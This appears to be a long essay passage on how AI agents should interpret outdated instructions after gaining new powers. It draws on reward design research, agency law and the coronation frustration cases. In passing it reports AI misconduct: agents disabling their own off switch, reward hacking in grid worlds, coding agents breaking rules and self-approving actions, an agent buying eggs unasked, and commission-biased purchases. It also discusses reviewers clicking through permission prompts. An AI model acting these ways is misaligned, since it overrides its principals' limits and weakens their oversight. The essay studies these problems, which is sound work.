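Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be key to solving the problem. Questions take up people's time, so an agent needs a way to decide when one is worthwhile. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes one. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value. The rule reduces to two cut-off probabilities, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

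The same sums work for the invoice assistant. Suppose a payment that the owner wants saves her £8 worth of time, an unwanted one costs her £400, and a question costs her £2 in lost attention. Let p be the chance that she would object to the payment. If the old routine of drafting an email counts as zero, the expected values are:

- Act: 8(1 − p) − 400p
- Ask: 8(1 − p) − 2
- Hold back: 0

Asking costs £2 and avoids an expected loss of £400p, so acting without asking is better only if p is below 0.5%. Asking is better than the old routine if £8(1 − p) is more than £2, which means p is below 75%.

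| Chance that the owner objects | Act | Ask | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £7.18 | £5.98 | £0 |
| 5% | −£12.40 | £5.60 | £0 |
| 80% | −£318.40 | −£0.40 | £0 |

A standing instruction governs many actions, which strengthens the case for asking. Suppose one answer settles 50 payments, and a mistake would recur in each. The question still costs £2, but acting without asking puts £20,000 at risk, so it is better only if p is below 0.01%. Asking also beats the old routine for any p up to 99.5%. These figures assume that nobody notices the mistake before the last payment. If the owner would catch it after five payments, the 0.01% threshold rises to 0.1%.

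The results depend heavily on the £400. If the owner could reverse an unwanted payment for £8 in total, the assistant should make a single payment without asking whenever p is below 25%. An agent should probably give more weight to whether an action can be reversed than to whether it is new.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general result about asking. Its robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. Proposing is never worse than the alternatives if the human always decides correctly and the proposal costs nothing. For a single invoice, the paper's formula values a free question at the smaller of 400p and 8(1 − p), so a £2 question is worthwhile when both are above £2. The guarantee no longer holds if the human makes mistakes. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the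 toddler switch it off.

### Where the estimate of p comes from

The arithmetic takes p as given, but the instruction gives the agent little or no evidence about p when the ability is new. The agent's estimate comes almost entirely from its prior, which is what it believed about people in the owner's position before it read her instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. If none of the candidate rewards in the robot's sample penalises lava, worst-case planning won't keep the robot out of it.

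This is a serious weakness for a single payment, where priors of 0.3% and 3% lead to different choices. It matters less for an ability the agent will use often. With 50 payments, asking once is the best choice for any p between 0.01% and 99.5%, and few honest estimates about a new ability will fall outside that range.

Language models start with a much richer prior than Alice's robot had, but they can still recognise a hazard and fail to avoid it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a well-known set of grid worlds into text and gave four models only the map, their own position and a list of moves. They checked the reasoning of one model, GPT-5-mini, and found that it correctly identified the tiles marked L as lava. But in the world that tests whether an agent copes with a changed layout, it averaged −34 points, where the maximum is about 40, and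 the best of the four models averaged −6.5. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the safe gap and moved up into the lava. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about current agents from their scores.

The agent can also improve its prior by asking better questions. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice trains an assistant to buy flights. She penalises high prices and stopovers but forgets overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one in training. It later buys her a cheap overnight flight. Under the active method, the assistant first asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight. Her answer reveals a preference that her original reward function left out. With simulated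 users, this approach beat ordinary inverse reward design in new environments, sometimes after only five questions.

Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training, and they give lava as an example. Overnight flights, by contrast, were on the list when Alice wrote her reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) offers a partial remedy, in which the system proposes new environments chosen to reveal as much as possible about what the designer wants. The invoice assistant could similarly describe its new ability and show the owner three or four bills that it might pay. That works only if the assistant can tell which cases would surprise her.

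### Penalising large effects

If one software update gives the assistant a spell-checker and a bank login, a rule based on novelty alone would treat them the same way, because the old instructions contain no evidence about either. An alternative is to penalise actions for how much they change the assistant's future options, whether or not the actions are new.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of extra goals besides its main one. For each extra goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score that the agent could still achieve on that goal after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

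R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the stated reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that leaves the agent's prospects on the extra goals unchanged costs nothing.

To see how this could separate the assistant's new powers, suppose there are two extra goals, and doing nothing leaves 10 points attainable on each. Paying a £480 stationery bill lowers one of them to 9.8. Signing a three-year contract lowers them to 7 and 9. The changes are 0.2 and 4 out of a total of 20, or 1% and 20%. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalties are about 0.007 and 0.134. If each action earns 0.1 in stated reward, paying the bill is still worthwhile and signing the contract isn't. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has applied the method to invoices.)

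Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In others, it could bump into a person or disable its own off switch. An ordinary learning agent failed in three of the five worlds, while an agent using the full version of the new method passed in all of them. The method's extra goals were random, and five were enough in the crate world. They reason that most goals depend on the same things, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will tend to protect the goal its designer forgot to state.

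The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because avoiding a shutdown would increase what the agent could achieve, and they wanted that to count as a side effect. Penalizing gains is also useful for agents whose powers are growing. An agent that accepted administrator rights over the company's bank account would incur a penalty even if it moved no money.

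The designer still has to choose λ. In the grid worlds, the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1, and a low λ let the side effects back in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on the method by raising the penalty after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones. Some evidence suggests that side-effect penalties can also help language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that did favours for one another, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. A penalty for such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours designed as traps. The penalty also reduced the overall favour rate from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less.

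A side-effect penalty misses errors whose effects are small. Paying a cleaner's £450 bill a second time changes the company's options about as much as paying the stationer does. The assistant needs to know that the company doesn't owe the money, which it can't learn from a measure of impact.

### Questions that people stop reading

In the invoice example, the £2 question gets a reliable answer. Real answers are less reliable, particularly when the questions are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

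With a reviewer like that, asking may not be worthwhile at all. Let c be the chance that the owner catches a payment she would object to, and assume that she always approves the ones she wants. The value of asking becomes

8(1 − p) − 2 − 400p(1 − c)

Asking beats acting if p is above 0.5%/c, and it beats holding back if p is below 6/(408 − 400c). Both can be true only if c is above 25.5%. When c is 13.6%, p would have to be above 3.7% and below 1.7%, which is impossible. Asking is then never the best option, because an unread question gives very little protection despite the appearance of consent. The assistant should pay if p is below about 2%, and otherwise go back to drafting emails.

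The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner does. Anthropic was also announcing that an automatic check would replace most of these prompts, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent approve its own actions. Some prompts showed only a command, without its effect on the user's files, so reading them carefully wouldn't have helped much.

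Asking about larger decisions seems to work better. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of that difference must come from plans being more open to dispute than routine commands, but it also suggests that people read a question when they care about the subject. The invoice assistant would do better to ask once whether it may pay routine bills up to some limit than to send 50 prompts for 50 bills.

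An agent may be able to ask fewer questions as it learns. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that mostly follows a default policy and asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations. It proves that the agent can eventually perform nearly as well as the best policy while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. That assumption is less reliable when the agent gains a new ability, because permission to pay a stationer may not carry over to signing a contract with one.

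When an agent asks also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search old records for an answer, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the model, having other work is often a reason to ask sooner, since the person can reply while the agent works. For the invoice assistant, this would mean sending the question about payments at once and drafting emails in the meantime. In simulations, their method for coordinating the agents cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. They assume that the person always answers correctly, so the savings would be smaller with a tired reviewer.

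An agent can also ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark in which ten language models all asked for clarification too rarely, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. Searching the records first, as Wang and colleagues allow, would prevent some of that guesswork. But records from before the upgrade can show only which suppliers the owner pays and how promptly, not whether she would let the assistant pay them for her.

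## An employee told to buy no more horses: the law of agency

People who work for others have always had to work from instructions that later became outdated. Under American agency law, an agent must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes, according to *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015). Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke, was the chief drafter of the American Law Institute's Restatement, which isn't legislation but which courts rely on heavily. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, she writes that results are often the same even in the seven states that have put general agency law into statutes.

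Suppose the owner of a menagerie tells an employee, "Buy no more horses." Later a horse dies, or a bargain appears. Taken literally, the order forbids buying a horse in either case. But the owner may have wanted to stop spending money on horses, or only to keep the number she had. If she cared about the number, she would probably want the dead horse replaced.

### What the owner wants today

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reprints section 2.02 of the Restatement, the governing rule. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives "when the agent determines how to act". If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning controls. Otherwise the agent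 must read it as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances the agent has notice of. A draft rule from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on commercial law, similarly authorises all acts necessary "in the circumstances" to achieve the purposes of the grant of authority.

So the employee has to think about why the owner gave the order and what has happened since. If she gave it while complaining that all twelve stalls were full, and a horse has since died, he can reasonably believe that she would want a replacement. If she had just read the feed bill, he can reasonably believe that she would not, because a replacement would undo the saving from feeding one fewer horse. If she gave no reason, he has little basis for either belief and should call her.

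The case is easier to decide when the employee finds a horse at a bargain price. People often buy horses they don't need because the price is low, and an owner who forbids purchases has presumably thought of that. A bargain is no evidence that she has changed her mind, though she may want to hear about it.

The test in section 2.02 is close to the purposive reading, but it depends on what the agent can reasonably believe the author wants when the agent acts, rather than on her aim when she gave the instruction. The two can lead to different answers if she gave the order because she was short of money and the employee knows she has since inherited a fortune. Her original aim no longer supports the ban, but he would still be rash to conclude that she now wants horses.

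The test also works when the employee changes. Suppose he learns to breed horses, which neither of them had considered when she gave the order. Breeding isn't buying, so it complies with her words. If she gave the order because the stalls were full, he can't reasonably believe that she wants foals. But if she gave it because the dealers were dishonest, she may want him to breed horses. Whether he could breed them when she gave the order matters only as evidence of what she meant.

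### Obedient and still in breach

An employee who fills the crowded stable by breeding foals can't defend himself by saying he bought no horses. Section 2.02 protects only a reasonable reading, and section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that this duty is so general because a principal can't make every desire explicit. The duty is supposed to make a complete list unnecessary.

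Section 8.11 also requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to provide facts that the agent has reason to know the principal would want. If the employee obeys the ban but never mentions that the horse has died, he has probably breached this duty, and the owner has lost her chance to revise the order. A principal can waive the duty, as the owner of the invoice assistant seemed to do when she told it not to bother her. The assistant would have to interpret that waiver in light of her present wishes too.

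If the employee knows that the owner wants no purchases of any kind and buys the bargain horse anyway, he breaches his duty under section 8.09 to comply with lawful instructions. This is true even if he buys it because he is sure it will please her, and even if he could resell it for twice the price. She may choose to adopt the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but he can't make that choice for her.

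DeMott explains that an agent is an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, act as substitutes and decide what would be best for the beneficiary. An employee is an agent, so he has to ask what the owner wants, even when he thinks she is wrong about what would be good for the menagerie.

### The unguarded general

An agent can also go wrong by acting on the larger purpose behind its orders. Suppose a patrol is ordered to find the enemy's camp and return unseen, and on the way it meets an enemy general with no guards. The soldiers reason that scouting is meant to help win the war, that losing a general would hurt the enemy, and that their commander would have ordered his capture if she had imagined it was possible, so they seize him. But the commander may have been planning a surprise attack at dawn, and the general's disappearance would put the enemy camp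 on alert. Or she may have been secretly negotiating a surrender with him.

The soldiers understood why she needed to know where the camp was, but they knew much less about how she meant to win the war. An agent who moves from the immediate purpose of an order to the purpose behind it usually has worse information at each step. It is therefore safer to use a larger purpose to choose between ways of carrying out an order than to replace the order with a better one.

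The drawback of that limit is that the general will be long gone by the time the patrol can report him. A commander who wants her soldiers to take such chances can give them broader orders. Desai and Riedl cite the Restatement's commentary that the amount of specific instruction affects how broad an agent's implied authority is, and that a principal who grants wide discretion is bound by reasonable uses of it, even those she later regrets.

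### One signature, two effects

A routine act can also exercise a power the agent was not given. In a Restatement illustration that Open Casebook uses as an exercise, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. The manager understands from what the photographer has told her that she may not make other binding agreements. A magazine then sends a cheque with a line on the back saying that endorsement releases all claims. She has authority to deposit the money but not to give up the photographer's claims, although one signature appears to do both.

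Sometimes the extra effect does bind the principal. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute in which roofers opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers. Opening the packages was part of the job, and accepting the terms came with it. An AI assistant that can click "I agree" is in much the same position whenever it installs a program or opens an account.

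The owner's private limits on her assistant's authority may not protect her against an outsider. If the supplier reasonably believes, because of something the owner said or did, that her assistant may sign contracts, the assistant has what lawyers call apparent authority. The owner may then be bound by a three-year software contract she never wanted. She would have a complaint against the agent, but if the agent is a program, she probably can't recover her losses from it.

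### When permission runs out

Under Section 3.09, an agent's existing authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent, even if she has said nothing. Suppose the owner told her employee to buy six camels, and the camel house then burned down. He should stop buying camels without waiting for her to call.

An increase in ability can be such a circumstance. Suppose a purchasing program has clear permission to order a box of paper whenever it finds one for under £3. At first it checks one shop a day and orders about one box a month. After an upgrade it checks 5,000 shops and finds 40 boxes in one morning. Each order would follow the wording of the instruction and serve its aim of buying paper cheaply. Still, after the first few boxes, the program should conclude that its owner would not consent to the rest.

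New authority is harder to acquire. Under section 3.01, it has to come from a manifestation by the principal, meaning words or conduct that express her assent. If a software company adds payment powers to the invoice assistant overnight, the update isn't a manifestation of the owner's assent. If she connects the bank account herself, the assistant can reasonably infer some authority from that, though perhaps only to pay bills she has approved. An agent applying an old instruction to a new ability should therefore ask who gave it the ability and why.

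### Powers that need an express grant

The law of powers of attorney leaves less to the agent's judgment. A power of attorney authorises one person to manage another's affairs, often because the other expects to become too ill to do so. Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for American states, lists acts that an agent may perform only if the document expressly grants the power, such as making gifts, creating or revoking a trust, changing a beneficiary designation, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else. The drafters chose these acts because they put the principal's property and estate plan at risk, and their commentary says that these powers cannot be inferred from a grant of general authority.

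This is a clear-statement rule, which means that by default a far-reaching power exists only if the text expressly grants it. Suppose a woman has given each grandchild $1,000 every birthday for ten years and then develops dementia. Her son holds a general power of attorney. Section 2.02 would probably let him write the next cheque because he knows what she would want, but section 201 does not, because the document doesn't mention gifts.

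The rule is stricter partly because the woman can no longer correct him and partly because strangers have to rely on the document. A bank clerk can check whether it mentions gifts, but not what a customer with dementia would have wanted. The Act protects people who accept an acknowledged power of attorney in good faith, without requiring them to investigate. Its drafters cite a 2002 survey in which 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept powers of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. People would presumably be even less willing to accept a document whose meaning depended on the agent's account of the principal's wishes.

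Powers of attorney written before email existed could not have mentioned access to it. In 2014 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved an act on access to digital assets. Under that version, an agent could obtain the content of the principal's electronic messages only to the extent that the power of attorney expressly granted that authority. PATLAC (2014), a commission that advises on probate and trust law in Maine, noticed that the state's power-of-attorney act did not provide for such a grant and recommended amending it to do so.

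The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) kept the rule for agents, though strictly it governs what the email provider must disclose. The provider must hand over the content of messages only if the power of attorney expressly grants authority over that content. An agent with general authority can still get a catalogue of the messages. According to a staff summary of the Oregon Legislature's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2016), this catalogue shows who wrote to whom, at which addresses, and when.

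The larger change concerned other fiduciaries, such as executors. The Uniform Law Commission's *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA* explains that the original version treated email like paper mail, so a fiduciary with access to a person's paper mail would also have had access to their email unless the person had prohibited it. Technology firms and privacy advocates objected that email is different, and the revised act made electronic communications private by default. This exception is limited. A bill in the Alabama Legislature (2016) to adopt the revised act extends the fiduciary's traditional power over tangible property to computer files, web domains and virtual currency, but restricts access to email, text messages and social media accounts.

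The analogy with paper mail reasonably relied on purpose, since an executor needs to find debts and assets wherever the records are. But it overlooked how much more email access reveals, because an inbox may contain almost everything, not just the letters that someone decided to keep in a desk drawer. The distinction between catalogue and content is a good compromise, and a similar one would suit the invoice assistant. Its general instruction could cover listing the bills that are due, but paying them would need express authority.

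One weakness of clear-statement rules is that drafters can list only the dangers they know about, and a document signed in 1985 is unlikely to mention email. The rule is also hardest on people who can no longer sign a new document, although they most need protection from a dishonest agent. An AI agent's principal can usually add the missing sentence in a minute, so an express-grant rule is much less burdensome for people using AI agents than for families, at least for a short list of dangerous powers.

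Delegation probably belongs on that list. AI agents can now start other agents to share their work, and an instruction written for a single assistant won't mention this. Section 3.15 of the Restatement and Section 201 both require an agent to have authority to appoint a subagent. The Restatement allows that authority to be implied, while Section 201 requires the document to grant it explicitly. Section 201 is the better rule if the new agents will inherit a bank login.

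### Agents that nobody can sue

Scholars disagree about whether any of this law should apply to software. Desai and Riedl argue that it applies only by analogy. Legal agency depends on mutual consent, and they maintain that a program can't consent. They also worry that companies will treat their software as a separate agent to escape liability. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, but a tribunal rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

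Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law as a specification, a description of goals and harms that engineers can design for. Section 2.02 suits this use well because it is mainly a rule about evidence. Whether an owner would want a dead horse replaced doesn't depend on whether her agent has consented to anything or could pay damages.

A human agent has incentives to follow the rule, since one who exceeds his authority may become liable for the deal, lose his pay or owe punitive damages. Desai and Riedl point out that software doesn't respond to these threats as a person would, and they put more trust in technical barriers. In one of their examples, an AI agent tries to buy a rare book after competition between two automated sellers has pushed the price to $24 million. The customer's card company declines the payment, and the agent reports that the purchase failed.

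That example is a favorable case for card limits, which catch only absurdly large mistakes. Desai and Riedl also describe a *Washington Post* reporter whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without consulting him. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but the reporter learned of the purchase from his card company. A single misread instruction will usually cost about as much as the eggs. A card limit also assumes that the agent cannot ask the bank for a higher one.

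Desai and Riedl are more confident about keeping the principal informed. They write that developers can require software to report to its principal, "with little room to disobey". That is plausible for a log that the surrounding software writes automatically, but less so for a report written by the model itself, given how often coding agents in the experiments described earlier broke explicit rules.

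Human agents with special skills have to use them, and the same standard would require more of a more capable model. The test in Section 3.09 is what the agent *should* conclude. A weak purchasing program might be excused for not realising that 40 boxes of paper are too many, but one that can negotiate a contract has no such excuse. An upgrade that improves an agent's understanding can therefore make its authority lapse sooner.

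### Whose side the software is on

Much of agency law exists because human agents are tempted to profit at the expense of the people they act for. A program has no such temptation, but the company that supplies it may. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks for a phonograph costing less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller has the same model for $300, because the more expensive seller pays the AI company a commission. The purchase follows the user's instruction, and the user may be quite pleased with it, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to add loyalty to the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

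A new ability can create a conflict of this kind. While the invoice assistant could only draft emails, its maker had little to gain from steering the owner's money. Once the assistant can choose suppliers, its maker could earn a commission on every choice, and the owner's old instruction to "deal with" invoices does nothing to prevent this.

Old consent is weaker when the agent's interests diverge from the principal's than it is elsewhere in agency law. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only to a specific act, or to a type of act she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also have disclosed the important facts. DeMott contrasts this with ordinary authority, where consent given in advance can bind a principal to later deals she would rather avoid. So if the owner accepted the software's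 terms when it could only write emails, her acceptance shouldn't cover commissions on purchases. This rule for conflicts of interest is the closest agency law comes to the conservative reading.

A company may be able to prevent the duty from arising. DeMott explains that a contract can't simply disclaim fiduciary duties if it otherwise creates an agency relationship, but it can keep certain matters outside the agent's role. Auction houses do this when they reserve the right to consult experts over a seller's objections. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, customers who had bid for hotel rooms sued the travel site for secretly keeping the difference between their bids and the lower rates it paid. The court held that Priceline was not their agent because they had no right to control how it obtained the rooms. An AI shopping service could make the same argument, but it would be less convincing if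 users constantly gave the service instructions.

OpenAI's published rules rank a deploying company's instructions above a user's, so Desai and Riedl conclude that an agent following such rules would legally represent the company. The invoice assistant's owner may think she is its principal when her software supplier has a better claim to that role.

### Speed and many principals

If the menagerie's employee misjudges what the owner wants, he buys one horse and she sees it in the yard, but a program can repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks. Desai and Riedl suggest that an AI agent should explain its understanding of a request before taking any irreversible action. In their example, a user says at 3 p.m. that a document urgently needs to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the agent chooses a $150 courier over a $75 one. If the agent first explains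 that it chose the faster-sounding service because the request was urgent and set no price limit, the user has a chance to add one.

That works for one parcel, but several hundred explanations would go unread, just as several hundred permission prompts would. The agent should explain its interpretation once for each type of action, and report again if the number or size of the actions differs from what it described.

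Under section 8.06, an agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell each side that it also represents the other, disclose the facts that would affect their judgment, and deal fairly with both. One AI model could easily draft a supplier's demand for payment in one session and the invoice assistant's reply in another. If the sessions share no information, this is less troubling than a human bookkeeper working for both companies, though the two sides might still want to know.

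A bigger problem is that copies of an AI model share habits of interpretation. A human employee learns how a particular owner talks, and section 2.02 gives priority to any private meaning the agent knows. A model that starts each session without such knowledge has to rely on how a reasonable person would read the instruction. If it wrongly reads "deal with invoices" as permission to pay them, it may make that mistake for thousands of small businesses on the day it gains access to their bank accounts. The company releasing the update knows in advance which powers it is adding, so it could ask each owner about them before the model makes any payments.

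## Contracts whose basic assumption fails: the coronation cases

King Edward VII's coronation was planned for 26 June 1902, with processions through London on that day and the next. Early on 24 June, officials announced that the ceremonies would not go ahead because the King was ill. Some people who had hired rooms and seats along the route, or boats for a naval review, refused to pay.

Agency law lets an employee follow the employer's present wishes. A contract is less flexible because each side has promised something to the other, and neither promise lapses when one side changes its mind. But if both sides took something for granted that turns out to be false, and it was basic enough, English courts release them both under a doctrine called frustration. Old instructions to AI agents also rest on unwritten assumptions about what the agent can do, so these cases may help in interpreting them.

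### The room and the boat

Paul Krell went abroad and left his solicitor to let his rooms at 56A Pall Mall. C. S. Henry saw a notice in the window offering a view of the coronation processions, and agreed to pay £75 to use the rooms during the daytime on both days. He paid £25 at once and owed the other £50 on 24 June. The letters that made up the contract did not mention the coronation, but in *Krell v. Henry* (1903) the Court of Appeal held that Henry did not owe the £50 when the processions did not take place on those days, because both men had treated them as the foundation of the contract.

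Hutton hired a steamship to carry passengers to the naval review at Spithead and on a cruise round the fleet. According to LawTeacher's *Herne Bay Steam Boat Co v Hutton* (2018), he hired the *Cynthia* for 28 and 29 June. The review was cancelled because the King fell ill, but the fleet stayed where it was. In *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903), the same three judges held that the contract still stood and that Hutton had to bear the loss.

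The judges asked what the two sides were trading, and treated the wording only as evidence of that. The boat contract survived the cancellation of the royal event even though it named the event, while the room contract, which never mentioned it, did not survive. Lord Justice Stirling thought the boat contract named the review only to define the voyage more exactly. Lord Justice Romer thought the sightseeing concerned Hutton alone, since the owners were just supplying a ship.

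Lord Justice Vaughan Williams reduced the test to three questions. What was the foundation of the contract, given all the circumstances? Did the event prevent performance? Was it an event the parties can't reasonably have had in mind? He compared Henry with a passenger who hires a cab for £10 to go to Epsom on Derby Day. If the organisers call off the race, the passenger still owes the £10. Any cab would have done, and he could still insist on the trip, because his reasons for going do not concern the driver. The foundation of a contract has to be shared by both parties. Krell too had let the rooms only for the processions, so if the King had died, Henry could not have insisted on having them.

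In *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), the High Court distinguishes the cases by asking whether a lower price would have removed the complaint. Hutton would have had no complaint if the boat had been cheaper, because he had only overestimated demand. A lower price for the room would not have helped, because there would still have been no procession outside it.

The distinction is less secure than it sounds. Krell's barrister argued that his client had sold the chance to see whatever passed the window, and that Henry took the risk of seeing nothing. Romer had doubts on the same point but deferred to his colleagues' view of the facts. Henry could still have used the rooms and looked out of the window, so the King's illness prevented performance only if performance meant seeing a procession.

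The invoice assistant's instruction is more like the room contract, because both rested on something too obvious to write down.

### Twenty-two months instead of eight

In 1946 Davis Contractors agreed to build 78 houses for the council in Fareham in eight months, for about £92,000. Skilled labour was scarce and the work took 22 months. It cost the firm £115,233, about £20,800 more than the council paid. An arbitrator found that both sides had counted on adequate labour, and awarded the firm roughly £17,000 of the difference. In *Davis Contractors Ltd v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), the House of Lords decided that the council owed nothing more.

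Lord Radcliffe's test, which English courts still use, is whether the new circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different" from what the party undertook. Hardship and financial loss are not enough. He also thought a shared expectation proves very little by itself. When someone promises to finish in eight months, both parties assume that eight months will be enough.

Some earlier judges had asked what the parties would have agreed if they had foreseen the event. Lord Radcliffe thought nobody could answer that question. Lord Reid saw force in another judge's view that people who foresaw trouble would rarely agree to end the contract, and would instead haggle over exceptions and compensation. He also repeated an example about a milkman who misses a delivery because a tiger has escaped from a travelling menagerie. A court might well excuse the milkman, but it would be silly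 to pretend that his contract had always contained the words "tiger days excepted".

This is a good objection to one version of the purposive reading, in which the agent asks what its principal would have said about a new ability. The owner of the invoice assistant might have allowed payments only up to £200 and with a report every Friday. Her assistant can't deduce those conditions from an instruction about drafting emails, but unlike a judge, it can ask her.

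Lord Reid preferred to ask whether the contract, read in light of the circumstances when the parties made it, is wide enough to cover the new situation. The High Court accepted that this settles most cases, but not all, because even a long and careful contract may not provide for an event that nobody imagined. It was also willing to consider evidence of what the parties expected and assumed, including evidence from their negotiations that English judges normally exclude when they interpret a contract.

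In American law, section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981) excuses a party whose performance has become impracticable, and section 265 excuses one whose principal purpose has been substantially frustrated. Both sections require an event whose non-occurrence was "a basic assumption on which the contract was made". Neither excuses a party who was at fault, or one who took on the risk under the contract's language or the circumstances. Henry would need section 265, since he was able to pay.

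Kim (2008), in *Mistakes, Changed Circumstances and Intent*, groups these rules with impossibility and two kinds of mistake, and finds that no single principle unifies them. She separates assumptions that were already false when the parties agreed from assumptions that failed later. This distinction is also useful for software. If the invoice assistant could already make payments when the owner wrote her instruction, she was mistaken about the product and could have learned this from the manual, which would not have been possible if an update added payments two years later.

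### Foresight, risk and fault

Davis Contractors foresaw the risk and sent its bid with a letter saying that the offer depended on adequate supplies of labour, but the letter never became part of the contract. A party that could have guarded against a risk but didn't usually has to bear it.

Foreseeability is not decisive, however. Vaughan Williams pointed to shipping contracts that courts had ended because of delays at sea, which any shipowner can foresee. Anyone who buys AI software today can likewise foresee that it will gain abilities, but not which ones or when. It would be harsh to say that the owner accepted every power her assistant might acquire merely because she knew that software improves.

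The judges also looked at how the contract divided up other risks. It adjusted the price if wages or the cost of certain materials rose, and it allowed extra time for strikes. Lord Somervell inferred that the builder bore the risk of a shortage of skilled labour, which the contract left out. Inverse reward design relies on similar inferences from what an author leaves out. If the owner had listed five things the assistant must not do with the bank account and left out direct debits, the omission might suggest that direct debits were allowed. An instruction written before the assistant had access to the account has no such list from which to draw that inference.

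Finally, a party can't rely on an event that it brought about itself, even for sensible business reasons. The High Court describes a company that had promised to move a drilling rig and planned to use one of its two barges. That barge sank, and the company had committed the other to different customers. The Court of Appeal held that this choice prevented it from pleading frustration. In another case, a firm with five trawlers could license only three for a certain kind of fishing. It chose three, then claimed unsuccessfully that frustration had ended its contract for a fourth, the *St Cuthbert*.

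This rule suits AI agents. An assistant that asks the bank for wider access and gets it should not treat its owner's old limits as obsolete because circumstances have changed. The software company that added the payment feature also should not be able to claim that the owner's old instruction authorises using it.

### A headquarters on the wrong side of a border

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), an EU body, had about as strong a case for frustration as a tenant could have. In 2011 it committed to a 25-year lease in a building at Canary Wharf in London, which the landlord would not have built without a large tenant. The agency's floors included a conference centre with seating in the style of the United Nations. After the United Kingdom voted to leave the EU, the EMA told the landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease, because it would otherwise be paying for a headquarters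 in Amsterdam and another in London that it could not use.

Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules that the EMA's lease in Canary Wharf is not* (2019) reports that the EMA argued that it would lose the legal power to deal with property outside the EU, and that both parties had intended the building to be its headquarters. Wicks and Chew, barristers for the landlord, report that the judge rejected both arguments. He had started from the scenario most favourable to the EMA, in which the UK left the EU without an agreement.

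HSF Kramer's *Brexit isn't frustrating* (2019) explains that the lease contained carefully negotiated terms for transferring it to someone else. The parties had therefore considered that the EMA might leave one day, even if they had not considered why. Allen & Overy's *Brexit not a frustrating event for an EU agency's 25-year lease* describes the result as unsurprising and predicts that most other pleas based on Brexit will be hard to win.

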